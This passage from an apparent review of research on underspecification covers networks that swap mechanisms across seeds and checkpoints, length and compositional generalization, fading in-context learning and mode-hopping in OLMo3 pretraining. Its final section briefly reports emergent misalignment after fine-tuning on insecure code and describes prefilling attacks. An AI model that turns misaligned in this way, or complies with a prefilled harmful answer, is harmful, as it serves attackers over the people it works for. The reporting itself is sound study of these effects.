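A network doesn't always settle on a rule. Qin and colleagues trained networks for 300,000 steps and measured off-distribution accuracy every 2,000 steps. To compare how much it moved around, they used *total variation*, the average absolute change between successive checkpoints:

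$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

Here $\text{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy at checkpoint $t$, and $|T|$ is the number of changes averaged. The table applies the formula to four invented runs, each with five checkpoints and therefore four changes.

| Run | Off-distribution accuracy (%) | Sum of changes | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the surface rule | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 points |
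| Switches once | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 25 points |
| Oscillates | 0, 80, 10, 90, 100 | 240 | 60 points |
| Follows neither rule | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 points |

The second and third runs end at the same score, but only the second had the same score at each of its last three checkpoints. The first and last runs are equally stable, although only the first follows a rule. In a real run with about 150 checkpoints, a single complete switch adds only about 0.7 points to the total variation, so a network with low total variation may still have changed its rule.

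Qin and colleagues then trained networks on five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching sentences, with 50 seeds for each. In every mixture, the stable runs ended at 100% or 0%, while the unstable ones often ended in between. When one type of sentence dominated, most runs settled on the corresponding rule. More evenly mixed data produced more unstable runs. With 10% right-branching sentences, even the stable runs split between the two rules.

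In the unstable runs, off-distribution accuracy swung widely while training loss and in-distribution accuracy stayed flat. In some seeds, the swings continued even after the learning rate had fallen. The rule such a network follows in use depends on when the developer stops training, and neither training loss nor in-distribution accuracy would show that stopping at a different step could reverse it.

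### More varied sentences and commitment to a rule

The variety of the copied sentences also affected stability. Qin and colleagues measured variety by the number of different *syntax trees*, which are diagrams of how words group into phrases. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. The researchers always used 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded sentences to copy, and changed only the number of trees among the copied sentences.

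| Distinct trees | Training | Off-distribution behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | No general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Oscillates and varies between seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable | Structural rule |

Networks trained on only one syntax tree used the structural rule on statements with similar trees, but did no better than guessing on very different statements. Qin and colleagues call this memorisation, though the networks memorised sentence patterns, not individual examples. Because these networks were stable, a developer who repeated the off-distribution test during training could have thought they had settled on a general rule, unless the test separated familiar patterns from unfamiliar ones.

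In a second series, 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching and 1% were centre-embedded. The researchers varied the number of different trees within that 1%, which was about 500 sentences. As that number rose, the networks again went from stable memorisation to instability and then to commitment to a general rule, but this time it was the surface rule. More variety among the centre-embedded sentences made networks commit more firmly to the surface rule, even though such sentences otherwise favour the structural rule.

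In these experiments, variety mostly determined whether a run settled on a general rule, and the proportions of the two sentence types determined which rule. Adding varied data can therefore make training more predictable without producing the result the developer wanted. The range of 5 to 20 trees is specific to this small grammar and should not serve as a threshold for other datasets.

### Larger models and natural text

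The question-formation networks had about 19 million parameters (weights) and a vocabulary of about 70 words. Their sentences came from a simple artificial grammar. Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to larger models or to networks trained on many tasks. A network's design also affects which rule it learns. DuSell and Cotterell gave Transformers a *stack*, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first and so suits nested clauses. Some of these networks clearly favoured the structural rule when trained on the sentences alone.

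Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, ran a related experiment on natural text. They tested whether GPT-2-small, a 2019 language-model design, made verbs agree with their subjects, as in "Dogs on the donkey play the cello". They removed sentences that could distinguish the structural rule from agreement with the nearest noun, then trained on the remaining Wikipedia text in two stages. Each stage made eight passes through 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The first stage was in English, German, Russian or Japanese, and the second was always in English.

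On their main test, the models scored 51% to 56%, where chance is 50%. When half the sentences in an English first stage supported the structural rule, the final score rose from 56.0% to 61.5%. For the other first languages, the gain was under two points. These models did not reliably learn the structural rule from ambiguous text, and earlier evidence for it helped only slightly. But a score near chance does not show which rule a model follows instead. The experiment used only three seeds, and the researchers froze the Transformer layers during the second stage, so the mechanism could change little in that stage.

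Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, are more optimistic about what networks can learn from realistic text. They trained models on 10 million to 100 million words of transcribed speech, subtitles, stories and simple reference articles. Even with 10 million words, networks could do better than chance on a set of grammatical tests that included question formation. Yang and colleagues point out that most earlier successes on question formation came from synthetic data.

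Neither study replicates the switch from 0% to 100% at a larger scale. Unlike the artificial datasets, ordinary text contains a few disambiguating examples, which Yang and colleagues put at 0.22% for question formation. Ahuja and colleagues ran a control in which such examples made up about 9% of the training data and prevented the surface-rule subnetwork from forming, but they did not test whether a share forty times smaller would have the same effect. Ordinary English may contain enough disambiguating questions for a large language model to learn the structural rule directly, so the grammar experiments are a closer model for behaviours on which its training data contain almost no disambiguating examples.

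## Length and composition: results that vary with seed and training time

In the grammar experiments, the disambiguating inputs were sentences with an unfamiliar structure. Longer versions of familiar problems and new combinations of familiar parts can also separate two mechanisms. *Length generalization* is success on problems longer than any in training, such as 60-digit sums for a network trained on sums of up to 40 digits. *Compositional generalization* is success on new combinations of known parts. For example, a network that knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should also handle "jump twice". In both areas, networks with perfect in-distribution scores can give very different results outside the training distribution. These results vary both between seeds and between checkpoints of a single run, but only variation between checkpoints is evidence of a mechanism swap.

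### Two rules for adding longer numbers

Suppose a network learns addition from examples in which the numbers being added have up to three digits. A *position rule* has a separate instruction for each position that occurs in training: add the two units digits, add the two tens digits, add the two hundreds digits. It has no instruction for the thousands position, so it ignores any digit there. An *aligning rule* repeats a single instruction: move one place to the left in both numbers, then add the two digits and any carry.

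| Sum | Position rule | Aligning rule |
|---|---|---|
| 48 + 31 | 79 | 79 |
| 217 + 352 | 569 | 569 |
| 4,217 + 1,352 | 569 | 5,569 |

The rules agree on every sum of up to three digits. At four digits, the error depends on what the network does at a position it never learned. If it paired the 4 with the neighbouring 3 instead of the 1, it would answer 7,569. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reports errors of this kind in networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits. When adding 11-digit numbers, these networks often used digits next to the correct ones.

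### From 40 digits to 100

Transformers usually get information about the order of their input from a *position encoding*. An absolute encoding attaches a list of numbers to each position, so position 41 is new to a network that has only seen 40. A relative encoding depends on the distance between two tokens instead. Zhou, Alon and colleagues got their best results by combining four things:

- FIRE, a relative encoding that adjusts how strongly the token at position $i$ attends to an earlier one at position $j$. The adjustment is a learned function of $\psi(i-j)/\psi(\max\{L,i\})$, where $\psi(x) = \log(cx+1)$ and training sets $c$ and $L$. This ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is.
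- Random position numbers, drawn in increasing order from a range larger than any test needs, so that large numbers are not new at test time.
- Reversed digits, so that the network writes the units first and each carry is available when it is needed.
- Index hints, which are matching labels on digits of the same place value. With hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1.

They trained a network with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The best of ten runs scored over 98% on 100-digit sums. Without index hints, none of the four encodings they compared worked beyond the training lengths. With FIRE but the usual digit order, accuracy declined beyond 60 digits. Networks trained on up to 20 digits performed well only up to 25, those trained on up to 30 performed well up to 45, and those trained on up to 40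 performed well up to 100.

All ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. After 10,000 steps, all had a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy on familiar lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely. Two runs had accuracy near zero, so Zhou, Alon and colleagues excluded them from part of their error analysis. Data order also made a large difference in a further experiment with three sets of initial weights and five data orders. Some initial weights did well with every order, though three sets are too few to say how common such weights are.

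Results also changed within runs. Accuracy on 30-digit sums was nearly perfect early in training, while accuracy on 90-digit sums was still changing. The 90-digit accuracy mostly rose steadily with FIRE but was more volatile with other encodings, sometimes rising suddenly while in-distribution accuracy stayed the same. The same thing happened within runs on question formation.

Some of this variation could come from small differences in per-digit accuracy rather than from different rules. A network that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time will get about 90% of 100-digit answers completely right, while one that gets each digit right 99% of the time will get about 37% completely right. Excluding the two runs near zero, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and FIRE networks showed no systematic error. A run that scores 60% may therefore be following the same rule as one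 that scores 98%, only less reliably, while the runs near zero are more likely to be following a different rule.

### Two peaks across seeds

Ten runs are too few to show how outcomes are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of an addition network at each of several sizes, on sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. They also trained 250 copies of a network that counts from one number to another, on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on 60. At many sizes the scores were *bimodal*, meaning that most runs did well or badly and few fell in between.

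An average hides this pattern. Suppose that successful runs score 95% and failed runs score 5%. If half of the runs succeed, the average is 50%, which no run scores. If a somewhat larger network raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, the average rises from 41% to 59%, which looks like gradual improvement, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 95%. A developer who trains one network of each size may see that jump and conclude that the smaller network cannot learn the task, although 40% of its runs do.

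Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition networks. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. Counting did have a real minimum size, since single-layer networks were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on sequences of 60 with every seed, however wide they were. Average accuracy on counting was misleading. As the networks got wider, it fell before it rose because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

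All-or-nothing scoring could exaggerate the gap between the two groups. To check this, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, in which $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of a sequence $x$ and $X$ is the test set:

$$\text{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_{i}\; L\big(f(x_{0 \dots i-1}),\, x_i\big)$$

This score averages the loss on each sequence's worst-predicted token over the test set. The addition runs still formed two groups, so the scoring doesn't account for the whole gap. The counting runs were less clearly separated. Like the study of 100 BERTs, these experiments compare finished runs, so they don't show whether any run switched groups during training.

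### Compositional gains after the ordinary score reaches 100%

Some benchmarks test length and composition together. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the standard length test, networks train on outputs of up to 22 tokens and are tested on longer ones, but 80% of the test commands also contain combinations missing from training. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) found that transformers with absolute position encodings scored 0% on this test and those with relative encodings scored 20%. When training included outputs of up to 27 tokens, which reduces the problem of missing combinations, the scores were 30% and 100%. Csordás and colleagues attribute much of the failure to absolute encodings, because a network can learn to end its output at the positions where training outputs ended.

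They found that training time had a larger effect on COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Its off-distribution test includes new combinations of familiar words and structures. As in Murty and colleagues' grammar experiments, the problem was *early stopping*, which means ending training when the in-distribution score levels off. On COGS that score reaches 100%, so there seems to be no reason to continue.

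The original COGS study used early stopping and reported 35% accuracy on the off-distribution test. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 65%. Their best model, which trained for a fixed 50,000 steps, reached 81%. In some configurations, the checkpoint that early stopping would have selected was less than half as accurate off-distribution as the final one.

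This change happened within runs, and the seed mattered much less. Csordás and colleagues trained each COGS configuration five times, and the reported variation in final off-distribution scores was six points or less. How the network's input numbers were scaled had a larger effect. Two scaling options both gave perfect in-distribution accuracy, but their off-distribution scores averaged 62% and 80%.

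A developer who uses loss on an off-distribution validation set to choose a checkpoint could still choose the wrong one. On COGS and another benchmark, off-distribution loss and accuracy both rose during training, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the most accurate. This can happen if a network gets more answers right while becoming more confident in its remaining mistakes.

### Why two-hop reasoning fails on some known facts

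Wang, Yue and colleagues (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024) found an internal reason why one kind of composition doesn't extend off-distribution. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, like "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". Together, these imply a *two-hop fact*, that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The network had to give the year without first writing "Michelle".

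The training data contained every individual fact. For 95% of them, it also contained many of the two-hop facts they imply. The in-distribution test used other two-hop facts from the same 95%. The off-distribution test combined facts from the remaining 5%, which the network had seen only on their own.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its in-distribution accuracy was still no higher than 9.2%. That accuracy then rose to nearly 100% over about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Off-distribution accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

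To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. In their eight-layer network, the fully trained circuit had two stages:

1. The lower layers look up the first fact and find the *bridge entity*, Michelle.
2. The upper layers look up the second fact, starting from Michelle, and output 1964.

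The upper layers need their own copy of Michelle's birth year because they can't access the copy in the lower layers' weights. Training rewards storing a second copy only if the fact appears as the second step of some training example, and facts from the 5% never do. On the off-distribution test, the network still found the bridge entity but could not complete the second step.

Comparison also requires two facts, such as the ages of two people, but neither lookup depends on the other. The lower layers retrieve both ages together, and the upper layers compare them. One stored copy of each fact is enough, even if the network has never seen that fact in a comparison. The network again generalised only through grokking, but on comparison it also succeeded off-distribution.

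Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by making the first four layers share their weights with the last four, so that both halves could use the same stored facts. The network then began to do two-hop reasoning off-distribution too, though its accuracy improved much more slowly there than in-distribution. A larger network without shared weights needed fewer training steps but still failed off-distribution.

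The amount of training data also mattered less than the number of two-hop facts per single fact. If there are nine, a memorising circuit has to store ten facts for each single fact (the fact itself and the nine two-hop facts), while the general circuit stores at most two copies of the single fact. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so their ratio stays at five to one or more. Wang and colleagues see this result as evidence against a critical dataset size, but it fits the efficiency argument behind that idea. The general circuit has to store facts, so it grows with the data, unlike the general circuit in modular addition.

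Another mechanism replaced memorisation within a single run. The bridge entity was present in the network's activity throughout grokking, but its influence on the answer was weak at first and then grew. Unlike the variation in the addition task, the off-distribution failure comes from how the layers store facts, so another seed would probably not help.

### Predicting which tasks extend

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict length generalization from the task. They defined RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one Transformer layer. It has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one. Their conjecture is that a Transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

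1. One Transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program can express the solution.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and fails elsewhere.

The third condition is a form of the underspecification problem, with the added assumption that training tends to produce the shortest program. For instance, networks trained on counting examples of a single length did not generalise to other lengths.

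The conjecture matched results on seven tasks. Networks could handle inputs longer than those in training when counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying a list without repeats. To copy such a list, a network can find its last output symbol in the original list and write the one that follows. If the list contains repeats, that symbol may appear in several places, so the network has to keep track of exact positions. Networks failed on longer inputs when copying lists with repeats, doing ordinary addition and computing *parity* (whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s).

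The conjecture also explains two parts of the recipe for addition. Index hints remove the need to calculate positions, and reversed digits make carrying simpler. With hints but the usual digit order, networks could extend addition to longer random sums, which rarely have long chains of carries. They failed when every digit produced a carry, as in 381 + 619, and the chain was longer than any in training. Networks that wrote the digits in reverse succeeded on these sums too.

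*RASP-L* describes outcomes, not the circuits that networks learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a large Transformer starts out mixing many computations chaotically, so a short program may exist without being easy to learn. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extends the approach to programs that repeat a step as often as the problem requires. Networks designed to repeat steps this way outperformed the baselines at longer lengths on tasks such as parity and addition.

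Later theory asks how long the training examples have to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, study C-RASP, a related language whose programs count symbols. One C-RASP program accepts balanced parentheses nested up to four deep. Another accepts balanced parentheses of any depth. They first disagree on five opening parentheses followed by five closing ones, so training on strings of fewer than ten symbols can't separate them. For programs of size up to $c$, the *length complexity* is the worst such case:

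$$f(c) = \max_{P \neq P'}\; \min\{\,|w| : P(w) \neq P'(w)\,\}$$

Here $P$ and $P'$ are programs of size at most $c$ that disagree on at least one string, and $|w|$ is the length of string $w$. To find an input on which they disagree, one might have to search strings up to length $f(c)$.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate an upper limit on $f(c)$, even for programs that correspond to two-layer Transformers, because these programs can check whether a string's symbol counts solve an equation. For example, the smallest solution of $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$ in positive whole numbers is $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$. A program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts are such a solution rejects every string shorter than about two billion symbols, so up to that length it gives the same outputs as a program that rejects everything. No algorithm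 can decide in general whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, so none can calculate how long the training strings must be to rule out every such case.

For Transformers with fixed numerical precision, which is closer to real hardware, they proved that a limit exists but grows exponentially with program size. Both results concern the worst case, and addition or sorting may need far shorter examples. Both also assume an ideal learner that sees every string up to the chosen length, so they don't cover the effects of seeds or training time. Individual runs can fail even where the RASP-L conjecture predicts success. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues ran 20 trials of reversed addition at each training length, and at training lengths above 40 digits, most but not all trials extended perfectly to difficult 50-digit sums.

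### Larger models, pretraining and written-out reasoning

The evidence on model size is mixed. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that enlarging their addition network from 25 million to 268 million parameters did not noticeably reduce variation between runs. With FIRE, the larger network did somewhat worse, and a 5-million-parameter network beat it on 100-digit sums.

In language models, larger size did make some skills more reliable. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten seeds of the Pythia language model at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

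Baherwani and colleagues also looked within runs and found that the probability of the right answer jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. When they copied the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one, in up to 16 attention heads, they reproduced most of the improvement. This locates the change inside the network, but the network was gaining a new skill, not switching between two mechanisms that both already worked.

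To approximate training a larger language model repeatedly, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, then continued its training on news mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. With 10% MMLU data, 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or above. They still split into two groups when the share of MMLU data was smaller, so the larger model needed less of this data to avoid the split.

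These results may differ from those for addition because repeated strings and multiple-choice questions occur in the training data, so a larger model that learns to handle them reduces its training loss. Adding 100-digit numbers correctly does not affect the loss on sums of up to 40 digits, so greater size does not directly favour the rule that extends to longer sums. If this explanation is right, the Pythia and Qwen results are weak evidence that scale would make behaviour more consistent on inputs unlike the training data.

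Pretraining can raise off-distribution accuracy without making every run succeed. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image networks to decide whether two objects were identical, then tested them on other types of object. The best configuration, a Transformer pretrained on captioned images and fine-tuned on random closed curves, had a median accuracy above 95% on each of three unfamiliar types. However, one of its five seeds did much worse, as did two of five in the second-best configuration. A median or average over five runs can conceal such failures. The other configurations did not split this way.

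Writing out intermediate steps can let networks handle longer inputs on a task where they otherwise fail. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had networks write down the running parity after each 1, so each step depended only on the previous result. Without this *scratchpad*, the networks did no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than those in training. Most runs with the scratchpad solved strings of length 50 perfectly once the training length exceeded 35. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports a similar improvement from combining a scratchpad with a bias toward recent tokens, which led networks to a step-by-step solution.

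Every run failed at the longer lengths without the parity scratchpad. With it, most runs succeeded but some still failed, so it didn't make the seeds more consistent. The scratchpad's format also matters, since one that required a more complicated program made networks worse at finding the most frequent item in a list.

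## Changes of mechanism during language-model training

A language model can take an answer from its weights, which hold what it learned in training, or from its prompt, the text it receives as input. A large model can often do an unfamiliar task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The prompt and the weights often supply the same answer, so training could move a model from one source to the other without changing its answers on familiar text.

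### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a task in which the labels in the prompt and the labels memorised in training always agree. They trained Transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a label except the last, whose label the network had to supply. Three of the eight labelled characters came from the same class as the last one, so the network could find a match in the prompt and copy its label. Every class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 classes.

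The table shows a simplified version with two labelled characters. In training, character A always has the label 24 and B always has 25.

| Sequence | Answer copied from the prompt | Answer recalled from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A = 24, B = 25, then A (training) | 24 | 24 |
| A = 0, B = 1, then A | 0 | 24, which is wrong here |
| C = 30, D = 31, then A | No match to copy | 24 |

The last two rows are for the two off-distribution tests. The first gives familiar characters new labels, so only copying works, and the second leaves the character's class out of the prompt, so only recall works.

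Copying appeared first, peaked and then gradually disappeared, while recall slowly improved. Training loss fell throughout. An earlier study of the same setting ended after 500,000 steps, before copying peaked, so it did not show the decline. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. Singh and colleagues warn that developers might not notice the loss of copying, since the only visible change on the training sequences would be a small improvement.

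Deeper networks lost the ability at about the same rate. It faded more slowly when there were more classes, or when the distribution was moderately skewed, with some classes common and many rare. A suitable amount of weight decay prevented the fading for as long as the experiments ran, which suggests that copying needs smaller weights than recall. Singh and colleagues describe the fading as the opposite of grokking in a sense, because a more general solution gives way to a less general one.

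They do not know why the network ends up using recall instead of copying without weight decay. They guess that attention never matches two characters perfectly, so copying always leaves a little loss that recall can remove. Carroll and colleagues' regression networks also switched from a general method to one with slightly lower training loss.

### A swap that changes half of a circuit

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues repeated the experiment in a network small enough to analyze part by part. The network had two attention layers, and each prompt contained only two labelled characters.

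This network ended up with a hybrid method, in which it uses its weights to decide which label in the prompt belongs to the last character, then copies that label. It did barely better than chance when the right label was missing from the prompt, so it was not recalling labels from its weights alone. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong character, it chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time.

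Another test distinguishes copying from the hybrid method by swapping the labels in the prompt. The prompt then gives A = 25 and B = 24, followed by A. Copying produces 25, while the hybrid method produces 24. Early in training, the network mostly gave the copied answer. Later the two methods were evenly balanced, and by the end the network always gave the hybrid answer. Both methods were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

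Singh and colleagues located the change by combining weights from different checkpoints of the same run. When they gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, each behaved much as it originally had, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at some checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The change therefore took place almost entirely in the first layer, whose attention heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, while the second layer played nearly the same role in both mechanisms.

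The shared layer also helps explain why copying appears at all. When the researchers changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only copying could work, the network struggled to learn. It learned quickly once they supplied a second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training. A second layer from a network that had learned only the hybrid method also worked if it came from the middle of that network's training. Once the hybrid method had fully formed, copying did not appear even on data that allowed it.

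They summarise this in a small model of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(E_{\text{copy}}(a,b,c) + \mu\big)\,E_{\text{hybrid}}(d,b,c) + \alpha\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

Each letter from $a$ to $d$ is a vector standing for one part of a circuit, and each $E$ measures how far a method is from complete. Both methods need $b$ and $c$. Because the errors are multiplied, progress on either method lowers the loss. But if $\mu$ is above zero, finishing the copying method still leaves a loss of $\mu E_{\text{hybrid}}$, so completing the hybrid method lowers the loss further. The last term raises the loss when $a$ and $d$ are both present. In the simulation, $d$ has more entries than $a$ and takes longer to learn, so copying forms first and the hybrid method later replaces it.

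With $\mu = 0$, copying works as well as the hybrid method and persists. The researchers tried to produce this case in the real network by giving one character in the prompt exactly the same image as the last character, which makes matching easier. Copying then persisted, and in a 12-layer network it showed no sign of decline by the end of the run.

These experiments do not show that in-context learning fades in large language models. The 2023 study did find fading when word representations from the LLaMA language models replaced the characters, but the task was still to match items with labels. Natural language has many rare words and a skewed distribution, both of which delayed the fading in these experiments.

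### Sudden changes in OLMo3 and Apertus

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, looked for such changes in the pretraining of real language models. They used saved checkpoints of OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), whose developers have released both the data and the checkpoints. The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size, so undertraining is unlikely to have caused the results. The study left out the later stages of training, in which developers change the data mixture.

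Six tests compare a shallow way of answering with one that does the intended task.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Question | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Positive reviews labelled "negative", and the reverse | A new positive review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + *a* | 83 | 16 |
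| Successive answers | Problems whose answers count upwards | A new problem | The next number | The correct result |
| Plausible claims | Obviously true or false claims | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | No examples | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Personas | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who was your doctor? | None defined | The doctor's name |

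The best-known result comes from a version of the third test that the study calls "answer+1". The prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers count up from one: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3, and so on. All the answers are correct, so the examples fit both counting and arithmetic. The model then has to solve a new problem, such as 68 − 62. This is a disambiguating input because the model answers 33 if it continues the count and 6 if it does the arithmetic.

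OLMo3-32B scored 81% on these questions after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ten ordinary datasets, including sentiment classification, word problems and general knowledge, were stable across pretraining. Wen and colleagues call these reversals *mode-hopping* and report them on all six tests and in both model families. Smaller models gave the shallow answer more often throughout. OLMo3-7B, for instance, stayed near 0% on a letter-counting test with repeated answers. Larger models gave the intended answer more often after the same number of tokens, but not when compared at equal compute.

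The persona results warrant some caution because each persona has only five test questions. From 2 trillion tokens on, OLMo3-32B identified Hitler about 90% of the time, while its accuracy on questions that required a further fact swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Although the researchers sampled 200 answers to each question, a change on two or three questions would account for much of a swing.

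#### What the controls exclude

A model might fail these tests because it answers in the wrong format. Wen and colleagues avoided this by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. The exception was the persona test, which has no predefined wrong answers. They also found the reversals in the difference between those probabilities, so the reversals aren't caused by scoring answers as right or wrong.

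Another possibility is that the weights jitter from one training step to the next. To test this, the researchers resumed pretraining from a checkpoint for one step, using the optimiser's saved state and randomly chosen text. The probabilities hardly changed, even at a very large learning rate. The researchers also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which would cancel a simple back-and-forth movement. The reversals became smaller but did not disappear.

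These controls rule out noise on the scale of a single step. But the checkpoints in the "answer+1" result are about 20 billion tokens apart, and the controls don't rule out a fluctuation that builds up over many steps.

The probability control also does not rule out a fairly small internal change. As in the waterbird example, a modest reweighting could reverse every answer and change the probabilities considerably. Arithmetic and continuing sequences both help predict pretraining text, so OLMo3-32B probably had both mechanisms at all three checkpoints. Such a reweighting would still count as a mechanism swap, because it changes which mechanism controls the output.

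#### Evidence about circuits

Wen and colleagues published the study as a blog post in May 2026 and attributed the two kinds of answer to "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". A paper version followed in September. In its abstract, they refer only to different "computations" and say that the data in each stretch of training *may* determine which circuits prevail, whereas in the blog post they said that the data do. The more careful wording is right, since they don't identify a circuit in either version. Moving layers or attention patterns between checkpoints, as Singh and colleagues did in their small network, would be a more direct test.

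To explain this, the researchers propose that a model's limited capacity forces general circuits to compete with shallow ones learned earlier. One small experiment suggests that the training data affects the outcome. The researchers continued pretraining from one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections of text. With random text, the "answer+1" results kept reversing. With text from parts of the original run that had favoured either arithmetic or counting, the results settled in the corresponding direction. This was a preliminary test with one type of prompt.

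A model's results on different datasets mostly don't rise and fall together, though they should if the whole model switched between shallow and general modes. For two collections of film reviews with flipped labels, SST-2 and IMDB, the correlation across checkpoints was 0.43, and between sentiment and topic classification it was close to zero. It was strong only between paraphrased versions of the same dataset. Correlations were higher in larger models, but Wen and colleagues call the two modes "parrot" and "intelligence", which suggests a much more general change than they observed.

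The prompts are also designed to elicit the shallow answer. People rarely ask a question after 32 sums whose answers count upwards, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would notice a reversal. The study averages over four random seeds, but these only change the examples in the prompt. Each model was pretrained only once, so nobody knows whether a second run would show reversals at the same points. No other group appears to have published a replication.

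Earlier evidence suggests that smooth averages can hide abrupt changes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* tracked the loss on a million tokens of unseen text through five pretraining runs. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly. The timing of these changes was surprisingly consistent between runs. If mode-hopping behaves similarly, a replication should find at least some of the reversals in the same places, which would make bad luck in one run a less likely cause of them.

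### Checkpoints that respond differently to fine-tuning

A change that is invisible in a pretrained model could still matter if developers later fine-tune the model. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on three tasks and tested what else the models learned. In one task, the training examples gave the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, and the test asked what the function was. In another, the examples gave distances from an unnamed city, and the test asked which city it was. The models' success on both tests varied sharply between checkpoints.

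The third task tested emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Even the direction of the effect varied, with the same fine-tuning making some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely. The experiment measured the probability of fixed answer choices in pretraining checkpoints rather than finished assistants, so it does not show how large the effect would be in a deployed system. But the variation means that an experiment on one checkpoint may not predict how the same fine-tuning will affect a neighbouring one.

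The researchers also used these tests to choose checkpoints. OLMo3-32B did consistently better on the tests at 4.5 trillion tokens than at 4.9 trillion. After further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% on robustness to *prefilling attacks*, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and the later one scored 21%. The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint also beat the final pretraining checkpoint. The differences are large, but the researchers picked these two checkpoints for their contrast and compared them with only a few others.

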